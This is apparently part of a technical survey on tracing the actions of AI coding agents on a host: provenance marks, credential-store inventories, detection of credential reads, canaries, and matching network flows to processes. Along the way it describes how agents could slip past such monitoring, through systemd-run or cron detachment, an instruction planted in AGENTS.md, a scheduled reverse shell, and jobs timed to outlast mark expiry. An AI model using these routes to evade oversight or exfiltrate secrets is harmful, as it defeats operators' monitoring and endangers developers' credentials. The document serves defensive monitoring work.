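A monitoring tool can also attribute a process to the wrong parent if the original parent has exited. Linux assigns the orphaned process to its nearest living ancestor that has registered as a subreaper, a process that adopts orphans. A request for the orphan's parent process ID then returns the adopter's ID (Linux man-pages, *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, 2024). Background services often detach themselves this way on purpose, and a compromised agent might do the same. A sensor that stores the parent at fork and never overwrites it keeps the original parent, but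 a tool that polls the process list finds only the adopter, often the service manager, systemd. An operator who depends on such a tool can have a small launcher register as a subreaper, start the agent as its child and keep running, so that the agent's orphans stay under the launcher.

Threads are parallel strands of execution within a process, and Linux gives each one its own number. If a sensor stores marks per thread, a thread that reads a file may gain a mark while the other threads in the process do not, even though they share its memory. Agent-Warden avoids this by keeping one mark for the whole process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the thread that sent the prompt, because it links system activity to individual prompts. This can separate two parallel conversations in one agent process. However, one thread can pass work to another through shared memory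 without a system call, and the second thread does not receive the label.

### Schedulers, container services and shared accounts

An agent can ask another program to start a process. The `systemd-run` command, for example, passes a command to the service manager. According to the systemd manual page, that command runs in a detached environment with the service manager as its parent. If process 4140 had used `systemd-run` to run a second script 30 seconds later, the process tree would have ended at `systemd-run`, and the second script would have looked like a system service. The `--scope` option keeps the new process under the caller, but it does not work with timers. Docker has a similar gap because `docker run` only sends a request to a background service, which starts the container.

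The request itself remains visible, so a sensor can raise an alert when a marked process runs `systemd-run`, `crontab` or `docker`, or connects to the sockets of the services behind them. An analyst can then match the request to the resulting service or container by name. If the task does not need these services, the sandbox policy should deny access to them.

When a developer starts two agents from a terminal, both normally run under the developer's account, so a log that identifies only the user can't show which of the three caused a process. Linux also keeps an audit user ID, which is set at login and survives later changes of user, but it would still be the developer's. In Tetragon's sample, the audit user ID is 4294967295, the value Linux uses when no login has set one.

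A monitor can tie processes to the agent that caused them if each agent has its own account, container or control group (a set of processes that the kernel manages together). The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* states that a forked child starts in its parent's group and that adoption by another parent does not change its group. A process can leave only if a program with the necessary permission writes the process's ID to another group's `cgroup.procs` file, and a sensor can watch for that write. A single `systemd-run` command can start an agent under a chosen account and in a chosen branch of the control-group tree.

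| Identity | When the parent exits | When cron or systemd starts the process later | Can it separate two agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark copied at fork | Kept | Lost | Only if each agent has a different mark |
| Control group | Kept | Usually lost, unless the job is placed in the agent's branch | Yes, with one group each |
| Container | Kept | Kept if the scheduler runs inside the container | Yes, with one container each |
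| User account | Kept | Kept if the job runs under the agent's account | Yes, with one account each |

Unlike the tracking methods, a separate account also prevents the agent from reading the developer's private key unless someone grants permission. A job in the agent's own schedule still runs under the agent's account. But the account doesn't reliably show which processes the agent caused if the agent can become root or if another user later runs a file it wrote.

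### When influence passes through a file

Suppose an agent adds a script to a code repository as a hook that Git runs before each commit. The next morning, the developer commits a change and Git runs the script. The process tree correctly traces the script through Git to the developer's terminal, but it doesn't show that the agent wrote the script.

Bao and colleagues built a case that is harder to trace. Their agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the standard Linux job scheduler. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron runs the script, which opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the machine. A tracker that follows only the agent's descendants misses the script's process because cron started it. In their other case, one agent session writes an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a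 later session obeys it. The later session's process tree contains an agent, but not the one that planted the instruction.

To connect these events, a tracker has to mark files as well as processes. This turns the process tree into a provenance graph, because a file can have many writers and readers, while a process has one original parent.

### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden by Cui and colleagues keeps one bit for each process and each regular file. The bit is 1 if the object may have been influenced by a monitored agent and 0 otherwise. Four rules change it:

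- **Process derivation.** A child inherits its parent's mark at fork, and a process keeps its mark through exec.
- **Entity propagation.** When a marked process writes to a file, the file gains the mark.
- **Read-based propagation.** When a process reads a marked file, the process gains the mark.
- **Exit-triggered aggregation.** When a marked child exits, its parent gains the mark.

The exit rule covers the possibility that a child process passed something back to its parent. Short-lived children often return results through a pipe or an exit code, and Agent-Warden does not follow pipes. A child's exit need not change its parent, and Cui and colleagues present the rule as a deliberate overestimate, not as evidence that data moved.

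All four rules fit into one formula. Let τ be a row of bits, one for each process and file, and let *C* be a square matrix that describes a single event. The new marks are

τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ *C*)

where ∨ is OR and ⊗ is matrix multiplication in Boolean algebra, which uses AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. For one object *j*, this means

τ′*j* = τ*j* ∨ (τ1 ∧ *C*1*j*) ∨ (τ2 ∧ *C*2*j*) ∨ …

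The matrix has a single 1, in the row of the object that exerts the influence and the column of the object that receives it. For a write, the 1 is in the process's row and the file's column. For a read, it is in the file's row and the process's column, because the data flows from the file to the process. In a fork the parent influences the child, and in an exit the child influences the parent. In an exec the old version of the process influences the new one. A rename has no 1, since it changes a file's name and not its contents.

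If an event runs from *a* to *b*, the multiplication therefore reduces to τ′*b* = τ*b* ∨ τ*a*. The sensor looks up one bit and combines it with another instead of multiplying matrices. The rules can only add marks, because OR can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse.

One bit cannot show which agent was responsible. ActPlane stores 64 bits per object, one for each source named in its rules, and merges them with the same OR operation. A process can then have separate marks for two agents and a secrets file.

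### The example, event by event

The paper's test scenario starts with an agent, process 1001, which runs a script as process 1002. The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp`, then starts process 1003, which renames the file to `target_cpuinfo`. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine, process 1005, starts process 1004, the standard `cat` program, to read the renamed file.

| Event | 1001 | 1002 | 1003 | File | 1004 | 1005 |
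|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator marks the agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 forks 1002 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1002 writes the file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1002 forks 1003 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1003 renames the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1005 forks 1004 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1004 reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1004 exits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

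A 0 can also mean that the object does not exist yet, and a process keeps its 1 in the table after it ends. The table omits the exits of processes 1002 and 1003 because their parents already have the marks that those exits pass on.

The file keeps its mark after the rename because Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, which stays the same under the new name. A sensor that identified files by path would have lost track of the file.

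Before the read, the marks are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the matrix has its 1 in the file's row and the column for 1004. The product is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and combining it with the old marks gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). When 1004 exits, the 1 moves to the row for 1004 and the column for 1005, so the monitoring script gains the mark although it never opened the file.

The write to `monitor.log` at the end of the scenario shows why the exit rule is needed. If the script captures the output of `cat` and then writes it to the log, the data reaches the script through a pipe. Only the exit rule, which applies when `cat` exits, marks the script early enough for its write to mark the log. If the script wrote to the log while `cat` was still running, the log would stay unmarked.

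### How far the tests go

Cui and colleagues ran this scenario 30 times with each version of Agent-Warden on each of the two machines from their overhead test. They inspected each graph by hand to check that every rule behaved as expected, the mark remained after the rename and the chain was complete. All 120 runs passed.

On the same workload, Langfuse, a tool that records traces from inside agent software, recorded the agent's own steps but not the monitoring script's later read or the write to the log. The researchers acknowledge that this was to be expected. Langfuse can connect separate programs if they pass along a shared trace identifier, but an ordinary file does not carry one.

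The implementation followed its rules in all 30 runs of one prearranged scenario, a result that is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The researchers supplied the sequence of events and derived the expected graph from the same rules they were testing, so the test could reveal a programming error but not a bad rule. The scenario also included no ordinary work, so they could not count false marks on it.

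ActPlane provides broader evidence that kernel-level marks reveal activity that tool-call checks miss. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects and had an agent generate 190 traces of coding work, of which 114 broke a rule. The violations occurred directly in a tool call, through a script, or inside a file with a harmless-looking entry point. ActPlane detected 77.2% of them, compared with 34% to 40% for three methods that examine tool calls, which found almost none of the hidden violations. But ActPlane also wrongly flagged 18 of the 76 compliant traces, 17 of them because an agent had translated the written rule too broadly. The traces were too short to test what happens when marks accumulate over a long session.

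Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on their two cases and recovered both chains, using 165 log entries for the cron attack and 126 for the poisoned instruction file. With mark propagation switched off, compiling source code under AgentLoupe took about as long as with no monitoring. With propagation on, it took 7.7% longer. The researchers did not measure how often the tool adds a false link or misses a real one.

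### Over-marking and dependency explosion

Agent-Warden's rules can spread a mark much further than an investigator would want. In the example, the monitoring script keeps its mark for as long as it runs, so every file it writes and every process it starts becomes part of the agent's history. When the script exits, its parent gains the mark too. If the exit rule also applies to the agent's root process, the developer's terminal gains the mark when the agent exits, and so does every command the developer then runs in that window.

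Orphaned processes can make this worse. Cui and colleagues note that the exit rule may mark the process that adopted an orphan, such as systemd, instead of the one that started it. If systemd, the system's main service manager, gains a mark, every service it starts afterwards inherits it. Marks also spread through reads. If an agent edits one shared header file, the mark passes to the developer's compiler at the next build, then to the compiled program, then to the test run and its logs. The agent did influence each of these, but once nearly everything is marked, the marks no longer distinguish the agent's activity from the rest.

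*HADES* (2024) explains that in a long-running process, an analyst has to treat each input as a possible cause of every later output. Researchers who reconstruct conventional cyberattacks have long called this dependency explosion. A process that reads 200 files and then writes 50 produces 10,000 possible dependencies, of which perhaps a few dozen are real. An agent's control program fits this description well because it may run all day and read hundreds of files. *ProGQL* (2025) traces the problem to inferring dependencies from the order of events, since a record of system calls shows that a read came before a write but not that the data read was the data written. The resulting graphs can exceed a million edges, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), which also says that simple parent-child rules add links unrelated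 to the attack.

Some remedies divide a long-running process into shorter units of work and connect inputs only to outputs in the same unit. Early versions required developers to annotate or modify their programs. *ProPatrol* (2018) instead infers the units from system calls, treating each website in a browser or each email in a mail program as a separate unit. For agents, a prompt is the natural unit. To keep records from unrelated requests separate, AgentLoupe starts a new chain of events at each independent prompt and stores a link to the old chain. This boundary is approximate because an agent usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new prompt, so a hidden instruction in that conversation can still affect later work. An investigator should therefore follow the links between chains before ruling out an earlier cause.

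*Marlin* (2024) uses a simpler method, removing a mark after a set time or a set number of steps through the graph. This keeps the graph small, but an attacker can escape tracking by scheduling a job to run after the time limit. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of the field, described this weakness more generally, noting that methods that prune the graph depend on assumptions, such as that attackers act quickly or leave unusual edges. It considered more detailed data collection the only fundamental solution, and doing that with low overhead an open problem.

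A third approach is declassification, the controlled removal of marks. In ActPlane, a rule's author can clear that rule's marks, but an agent cannot clear marks from rules loaded before it started. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better system design could make declassification unnecessary. In its simulations, the number of agents, their connections and their tools strongly affected how far marks spread and how much useful work the resulting restrictions prevented, but no design eliminated the loss of work. The simulated systems block actions based on marks. Unnecessary marks do less harm in a monitor that only records, because they take up an analyst's time but do not stop tasks.

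Storing the rule that set each mark helps an operator judge the strength of the evidence. A chain made only of forks is strong evidence that an agent started a process. A chain through a file shows that the agent may have influenced the process, and a chain that depends on an exit is weaker still. An operator can send immediate alerts for fork chains and keep the others for investigations, where an analyst can check whether the file's contents explain what the later process did.

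### Marks that disappear from memory

Marks can also disappear too early. Agent-Warden's local-storage version attaches a file's mark to the inode object that the kernel holds in memory. The kernel can discard that object when memory runs short, and the new one it creates from disk when a program next opens the file has no mark. A reboot removes all marks. In the published test, the object was still in memory when the monitoring script read the file, tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. File marks are meant to cover delayed actions, such as a cron job that runs the following week, but by then the mark may be gone even though the file is still on disk.

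AgentLoupe stores its marks in eBPF maps keyed by each file's identity, so a mark can outlast the inode object. The maps are also held in memory, so they normally don't survive a reboot. Reused numbers are a problem here too, because many filesystems give a deleted file's inode number to a new file. The tracker has to clear the entry when a file is deleted, or an unrelated file may inherit the mark.

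Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks in an external database or in extended attributes, which are small labels that a filesystem keeps with a file on disk. Both add work to file operations, and an attribute needs protection from the agent, because on Linux the owner of a file can usually change its ordinary attributes. A copy of the event stream on another machine is a fallback. If it contains the agent's original write, with the inode number, path and time, an analyst can still trace the script to the agent after the live mark is gone.

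## Detecting reads of credentials

Once a sensor can trace process 4140 back to the agent, it can raise an alert when that process opens the developer's login key. This works only if someone has listed the key file as a secret. Many credentials on a developer's machine are in less obvious files or in no file at all, so the first step is to inventory them.

### An inventory of stores

*Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (Netwrix, 2026) lists where 14 AI tools keep their credentials. Netwrix offers a scanner for such files. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) maps the logins, settings and transcripts of four coding agents. The table adds the older credential stores that any program running under the developer's account can usually access.

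| Store | Typical location | Event that reveals an access | Access without that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | `~/.ssh/` | File open and read | Signing requests to a service that already holds the key |
| Cloud command-line files | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.config/gcloud/` | File open and read | Use of a token already in memory |
| `.env` files | Project directories | File open and read | Every later use of the loaded values |
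| Environment variables | Each process's memory | Open of `/proc/<number>/environ` by another process | A process looking up its own variables |
| Shell history | `~/.bash_history`, `~/.zsh_history` | File open and read | History in a running shell's memory |
| Browser passwords and cookies | The browser's profile folder | File read, plus a request to decrypt the key | An agent controlling a logged-in browser |
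| System keychains | macOS Keychain, Windows Credential Manager, Linux keyrings | Request to the keychain service | None, but a file sensor sees only the service |
| Cloud metadata service | Usually 169.254.169.254 | Connection to that address | Use of credentials fetched earlier |
| Agent logins and settings | `~/.codex/auth.json`, `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | File open and read | Tokens the agent passes to its tool servers |
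| Agent transcripts | `~/.codex/sessions/`, `~/.claude/projects/` | File open and read | Text already in the agent's memory |

The same product can need different monitoring on different operating systems. According to Netwrix, Claude Code stores its login in the Keychain on macOS but in a plain text file on Linux and Windows. Under the Windows Subsystem for Linux, Linux processes can also reach the Windows file, often with permissions that let any user read it. An inventory for such a machine should include both paths.

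Settings files deserve particular attention because many hold tokens for external tool servers, which connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One file may contain tokens for a code host, a chat workspace and a production database, so a single read can expose all three. Transcripts are less predictable. Kramer notes that they can include internal addresses, debugging output and commands that contain credentials. The developer Simon Willison publishes his Claude Code transcripts and was worried about exposing keys in them, so he wrote a scanner to find them. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) explains that the scanner also looks for common encodings of each secret, which a search for the exact text would miss.

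### How many secrets are on these machines

Most published counts come from companies that sell secret scanners. GitGuardian's product announcement, *Extending our mission with Developer Endpoint Protection*, reports an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop in the company's early-access programme, with thousands on some machines. A few such machines can raise the average considerably, and the companies in the programme may not be typical. GitGuardian's chief executive told Express Computer that 38% of the unique secrets were private keys and 22% were cloud, identity and secret-management credentials.

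He also said that 40% of secrets were in AI directories and logs. The company's announcement gives roughly the same figure, but only for secrets of high or critical severity. Neither version comes with a published method, but both suggest that an inventory that omits agent directories will miss many secrets.

The number of secrets found is a poor guide to how many matter. IT Brief New Zealand reports GitGuardian's claim that one laptop at a European telecom company held about 2,000 secrets, of which 10 were critical and seven of those still worked on production systems. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. An operator with limited time should first find out which credentials work and what they unlock, then watch those.

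Build servers need monitoring for credential reads as much as laptops do. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* states that 59% of the machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a wave of credential-stealing malware, were build and deployment runners. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, writes for GitGuardian that the malware took more than 10 valid credentials from over 44% of developer laptops. Since most of the compromised machines were runners, the 44% probably describes all of them, not laptops alone.

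### Accesses that leave no file event

A process receives its environment variables when exec loads its program, and afterwards looks them up in its own memory. The lookup needs no system call, so a sensor has nothing to record. If the developer in the invented build had exported a cloud key before starting the agent, `stamp.py` could have sent that key without opening any sensitive file. The operator can record the names of the variables present when the agent starts, without their values, and assume that every descendant has them unless a launcher removes them.

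MCP servers often receive their tokens through environment variables. The agent reads the settings file and starts each server with its tokens in the environment, so a malicious server package gets a token at startup without reading the file. An agent's own login file can also look unused if the agent gets its credentials from environment variables. According to Netwrix, Claude Code checks several environment variables before the file.

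Some services use a secret on behalf of other programs without revealing it. For example, `ssh-agent`, a standard program unrelated to AI agents, holds decrypted login keys and signs requests for other programs. A process that connects to its socket can log in to a server as the developer without reading the key. The socket therefore belongs on the watch list, and a sensor can record connections to it.

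To read from a keychain, a program sends a request to a system service, which opens the database. A file sensor therefore records the service as the reader. On macOS, a sensor can catch the start of the `security` command, which prints keychain items, but a program can also make the request without running that command. Windows can log event 5379 when a program reads from Credential Manager. Linux keyring requests travel over D-Bus, a local messaging system that few security sensors record by default.

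On Windows, a thief who copies Chrome's password database also needs a key that the Data Protection API, the system's encryption service, protects for each user. Google (2024) describes how to detect requests to decrypt that key. Windows event 16385 records the process ID of the program that made the request, and event 4688 records which program has that ID. An analyst joins the two and looks for programs other than the browser and its known helpers, such as `elevation_service.exe`. When Google ran a publicly available Python password stealer, event 16385 recorded its decryption of the "Google Chrome" key. This method can't detect an agent that controls a logged-in browser, because the browser itself decrypts and sends the cookies.

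Programs on a cloud virtual machine can get temporary credentials by requesting them from the metadata service. The request goes over an ordinary network connection to a local address, so a sensor needs connection events to tie it to a process. Some detection rules, including one listed in CraftedSignal's *SentinelOne Cloud Funnel*, search command lines for these requests. They can catch a `curl` command that contains the address, but not a Python script that makes the request in its own code.

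### Opened, read, used and unauthorised

The wording of an alert often goes beyond what the underlying event supports. For example, "the agent stole the key" combines four facts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Fact | Record that can establish it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A process opened the file | A successful open on Linux or macOS, or a successful Windows event 4656 for read access | Whether it read anything |
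| The process read bytes | The result of a read call, a Linux fanotify read event, or Windows event 4663 for reading data | What it did with them |
| Someone used the secret | The log of the service that accepted it | Which process or person, if several share the secret |
| The use was unauthorised | The service's log compared with the task and the permissions in force | The reason for the use |

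The Linux audit subsystem normally establishes only that a process opened the file. An administrator can watch the key in the invented build with one rule:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519 -F perm=r -F key=ssh-key
```

The `perm=r` filter (`r` for "read") checks whether a process asked for read access when it opened a file. It leaves out the read calls themselves because, according to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the rule tool, they "would overwhelm the logs".

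Windows logs a request for access and the use of that access as separate events. Event 4656 records the request and its result but, according to Microsoft, does not show that the operation took place. Event 4663 shows that a process used the access right, according to Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*. Neither event records how many bytes were read.

On Linux, fanotify, a file-notification service in the kernel, can report opens and reads as separate events, each with a process ID. According to *fanotify(7)*, the service does not report reads through memory mapping, can merge consecutive events from the same process, and can lose events when its queue overflows, although it then adds an overflow event to notify the listener.

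Tetragon can hook `security_file_permission`, a kernel check on file access. According to Tetragon's *Filename access*, this covers ordinary reads, optimised copying calls and io_uring. For memory-mapped files, Tetragon uses another hook that records the mapping but not the accesses that follow. Tetragon recommends limiting the `security_file_permission` hook by path and type of access because the kernel runs the check so often. The check runs before the data moves, so it does not show how many bytes the process received. Tracee's open event is similarly limited to showing an attempt, because it occurs before the file operation, according to Aqua Security's *security_file_open*.

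The number of bytes read can show how much of a credential a process obtained. Process 4140 read 411 bytes, so if that is the size of the key file, it read the whole key. A program that reads only the first few bytes to identify the file type gets almost none of the key. One process may open the file and another read it, because a child process inherits its parent's open handles.

An attacker can learn which secrets exist without opening them. Kramer built a discovery tool for authorised attack exercises, and its quietest version checks which agent files are present, how large they are and when they last changed. These checks need not open the files, so they would not trigger a rule on opens or reads. Sensors that report only changes miss reads as well. Kramer warns that the standard macOS file-event table in osquery, a widely used tool for querying machines, does not confirm that a file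 was read, and that modification events on Windows do not prove access either.

The logs of the service that accepts the secret may show whether anyone used it. An SSH server can log the fingerprint of the key that logged in, and a cloud provider's audit log can contain the identifier of an access key. A login to the code host with the developer's key at 10:09 from an unfamiliar address would be strong evidence that a copy had left the machine. The absence of such a login would be much weaker evidence that no copy had left, since a thief may be waiting, may need a passphrase, or may try the key on a server whose logs the company doesn't have.

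Whether an agent's use of a credential is authorised depends on what the person wanted. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of packaged instructions and scripts for agents, defines leakage as exposure to a recipient or channel that a skill neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose. This test is useful for agents generally. An agent asked to push a branch needs the code host's key, but it does not need to send that key to 203.0.113.40. Applying the test requires the framework log or another record of the task.

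### Why a list of paths produces too many alerts

When an agent runs `git fetch` over SSH, Git starts `ssh`, which commonly opens the private key. A rule that checks only the file path treats this the same as `stamp.py` opening the key. If 200 developers each had an agent that ran 40 such commands a day, alerting on every open would produce 8,000 alerts a day without any attack. Cloud credential files have the same problem, because the `aws` command, deployment tools and any test program that uses the provider's software library may read `~/.aws/credentials`.

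The alert should therefore fire only when the file is on the inventory, the process descends from an agent, and the program does not normally read that store. To learn what is normal, the operator records which programs read each store for a few weeks, including at least one release, and then reviews the list by hand. Without the review, the baseline would include any program that a thief was already using to read credentials.

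| Event under the agent | Normal reader? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/ssh`, started by Git, opens the SSH key | Yes | Keep the record |
| `python3 stamp.py` opens the SSH key | No | Alert |
| The installed `aws` command opens the cloud credentials | Yes | Keep the record |
| `cat` opens the cloud credentials | No | Alert |
| The agent's own process opens its login file | Yes | Keep the record |
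| A shell or script under the agent opens that login file | No | Alert |

A baseline should record each program's full path and a hash of its contents, since an agent can write its own program and call it `ssh`. For interpreters such as `python3`, it should also record which script is running. Otherwise, a script such as `stamp.py` could pass as a program that normally reads the credentials.

Audit rules can do only part of this. They can filter by program, but each rule accepts only one `exe` field, and the `ppid` field matches only a direct parent. In the invented build, the parent of process 4140 is `make`, so a rule for children of process 4100 would miss the read. It makes sense for the audit subsystem to record every open of a listed secret, and for a later step to check ancestry and the baseline. Having the kernel drop records of normal readers would save space, but an investigator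 may later need to know that `ssh` opened a key at a particular second.

Auditing narrower paths also reduces false positives. TrustedSec's *When on workstation do as the local browsers do* starts with a Windows audit entry on a browser's root folder, then suggests auditing the specific folders that contain credentials instead. Shell history produces few false positives to begin with. Interactive shells load it when they start, but the non-interactive shells that agents usually run do not, so a history read under an agent is worth investigating.

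Even a good baseline misses an attack that uses a program that normally reads the credential. For example, an agent following hidden instructions could run `git push` to a stranger's repository, and `ssh` would open the same key as it does for any other push. Detecting this requires knowing the destination or the instruction. Command lines can add some context. A rule in Elastic's *Update v8.19.23* flags a machine where commands request tokens for several clouds within five minutes.

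### Canary credentials

No task needs a fake secret, or canary, so accessing one is easier to interpret than accessing a real key. Where the operator puts a canary determines what it can detect.

A decoy file, such as `~/.aws/credentials-old`, can reveal a read if a sensor watches it. A fake key inside the real credentials file can reveal only the key's use, because the `aws` command reads that file during ordinary work. A fake value in an environment variable can also reveal only use, but it is one of the few ways to detect theft from environment variables, because reading them produces no events.

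GitGuardian's commercial canaries are planted keys that trigger an alert when used. According to its announcement, this includes credential-stealing malware finding a key and testing whether it works. A thief who copies the key but never uses it triggers no alert. A careful thief may also recognise the canary, because an AWS access key encodes the account it belongs to and some canary providers' accounts are well known. Monitoring the file for reads and also alerting on use of the key covers more cases than either alone.

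Canaries need careful placement because legitimate programs can open them. `ssh` tries several default key names when it logs in, so a canary called `id_rsa` can trigger an alert during normal work. Backup software, virus scanners and secret scanners read many files, including canaries, so they need baseline entries. An agent may also read a canary by accident while searching the whole home directory for a word. Even an accidental read shows that the agent can read outside its project, and the fake secret may now be in its transcript.

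A canary credential should have no real permissions, and each machine, or preferably each agent, should have a different one. If using a canary at a remote service triggers an alert, the canary's identifier shows which machine or agent it came from.

### Joining a read to its use

The inventory needs to include a public identifier for each secret, such as an SSH key's fingerprint or a cloud access key's ID, so that an analyst can connect a local read with a login elsewhere. The monitoring system should not store the secret itself. When an unusual process reads a credential file, the analyst looks up the identifier and searches the service's log for any use of that credential from that moment on.

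| Local record | Service record | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A normal reader opened the key | A login from the same machine a second later | Probably ordinary use |
| A new reader opened the key | No login found | Possible theft, and grounds to replace the key |
| A new reader opened the key | A login from an unfamiliar address | Probable theft and use |
| No read found | A login from an unfamiliar address | A copy from an earlier date or another machine, a store without read events, or lost records |

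The time allowed for a match has to be long, because a stolen key can remain useful for years after the read. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Shared credentials make the join less reliable, much as a shared user account makes attribution on the machine less reliable. *Agent Authenticator* describes a class of failure in which services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human. Giving each agent its own credential fixes much of this, and that credential can have narrower permissions than the developer's.

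### Short-lived and injected secrets

A token that expires after an hour gives a thief less time to use it, and it makes token requests worth monitoring as well as file reads. The issuing system logs each token it issues, and the analyst can compare these entries with the agent's tasks. A request outside any task, or from a program that does not normally request tokens, is suspicious even if no file read follows. Responders also have less time to prevent damage, so a daily review of reads would come too late for most hourly tokens.

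Many short-lived tokens depend on a longer-lived secret. Claude Code's access tokens last about an hour, according to Netwrix, but the login file also contains a refresh token that can obtain new ones, so the file still needs watching. Some tools run a helper program that prints a fresh credential on demand. For those tools, the event to record is the start of the helper, along with its parent process, instead of a file open.

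NVIDIA recommends secret injection so that the agent never holds the secret. In one common design, the agent sends a request with a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token before passing the request to the service. Even an agent with full control of its sandbox then finds no real token in its files or environment. The events to monitor are the proxy's reads of the token and any attempt by the agent to reach the proxy's settings or the vault that holds the token.

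The agent can still misuse the credential through the proxy. If it sends the proxy a request to delete a repository, the proxy may add a valid token and the service may carry out the request, even though no process in the agent's process tree has read a credential. The proxy should log the agent's identity, the destination, the operation and the identifier of the token it added. Agents that share a proxy need separate identities, or the service's log will attribute all their requests to the same account.

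## Tracing outbound connections to the process that made them

A credential read shows that a process had access to a secret, but to steal it, the process must also send it off the machine, usually over a network connection. A sensor on the host normally records which process opened a connection but not how much data it sent. A network monitor can supply the byte count, but it can't identify the process, so an analyst has to match the records from both.

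### The records one connection leaves

If `stamp.py` had contacted its server by name instead of by address, process 4140 would first have queried a name server for the address, then made a connect call, negotiated encryption and sent its data. A firewall or proxy along the route might also have logged the traffic.

| Stage | Typical fields | Does the record identify the process? |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Time, name requested, addresses returned | Yes on the host, if the sensor covers lookups. No at the name server |
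| Connect call | Time, destination address and port, result | Yes |
| Encrypted handshake | Server name the client asked for, encryption version | Not in a network capture |
| Data transfer | Start time, duration, addresses, ports, bytes each way | Only if a host sensor counts each process's socket writes |
| Firewall or proxy entry | Time, destination, matching rule, decision | Usually not |

On Windows, Sysmon's connection event records the process, the user, and both addresses and ports, but no byte count, according to the field list in EventSentry's *Event ID 3*. Sysmon's DNS lookup event records the process, the name and the result, and Sysmon writes it even when the answer comes from a cache, according to EventSentry's *Event ID 22*. On Linux, many programs hand their lookups to a shared service such as systemd-resolved, so the query on the network appears to come from that service.

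A connect event may show only that a process tried to connect, because many programs make the call in non-blocking mode, in which the kernel returns before the server has responded.

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, but the client's first message normally contains the server's name in readable form, because one machine may host many sites. The client chooses that name, so it shows what the client asked for, but not necessarily which service handled the request.

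Zeek, an open-source network monitor, summarises each connection in one line. A sample line in its documentation shows a machine sending 62 bytes to a name server in an exchange that lasted 0.067 seconds, but it has no field for the process. For TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, Zeek derives the payload byte count from sequence numbers, and according to the documentation this count may be inaccurate for large connections. Another field counts the IP-level bytes that Zeek saw, which include packet headers, so the payload count is the one to compare with the 1,130 bytes that process 4140 wrote.

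Investigators who have only network logs must infer what happened on a machine from the timing of its connections. Darktrace, a security vendor, had no host logs for a cloud machine that downloaded a file and soon afterwards connected repeatedly to a cryptocurrency mining service. Darktrace judged the machine compromised but could not confirm how the mining program had started.

### Joining host and network records

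Network records are usually matched to processes on five values: the two addresses, the two ports and the protocol. *zeek-osquery* (Haas, Sommer and Fischer, 2020) uses these to connect Zeek's records with process and socket data from osquery.

An audit record of a connect call contains only the destination, not the source port, because the kernel usually picks the source port itself. If two processes on one machine connect to the same server at about the same time, an analyst can't tell from the audit records alone which process made which connection. Haas and colleagues therefore added regular snapshots of open sockets. These contain both ports but miss any socket that opens and closes between snapshots.

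They tested the system on eleven Linux office machines over three working days, recording 344,366 flows (a flow is the traffic between one pair of addresses and ports). The system found at least one candidate process for 96.05% of TCP flows but only 50.43% of UDP flows. Name lookups made up 89% of the UDP flows. Of the flows with at least one candidate, 88.53% had exactly one, or 93.15% when traffic to name servers was excluded.

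These rates measure how often the system found a candidate, and the researchers report no check of whether the candidate was right. For 0.18% of attributed flows, the candidates included programs known never to use the network directly. This can happen when a process connects around when exec replaces its program, because the process ID stays the same. The test involved ordinary office work, while an agent's scripts often make the short connections that the system tended to miss. A current eBPF sensor can read both ports from the socket when the connection opens, so it should do better than snapshots.

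Records that contain every field can still be hard to match, because tools format addresses and ports differently. *An update on Community ID* (Kreibich, 2019) calls joining them by hand "tedious in the best case". Community ID is a standard hash of a connection's addresses, ports and protocol, which reduces the join to comparing two strings (Security Onion, *Community ID*). The hash doesn't include the time or the process, so connections on different days can have the same ID. The analyst still has to match timestamps, and should identify the process by its start time as well as its number.

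### What breaks the join

**Address translation.** A home router, container host or cloud gateway often replaces the source address and port of outgoing traffic. A monitor beyond that point records the new values instead of the host's, so the Community ID also differs. The analyst then needs either the translator's log of which inside port became which outside port, or a monitor on the inside. In the test by Haas and colleagues, traffic from virtual machines behind address translation appeared to come from the virtualisation program, which accounted for 2.29% of attributed flows. Reused addresses cause a similar error. When one machine left the researchers' private network and another received its address, late packets from the first machine's connections seemed to belong to the second.

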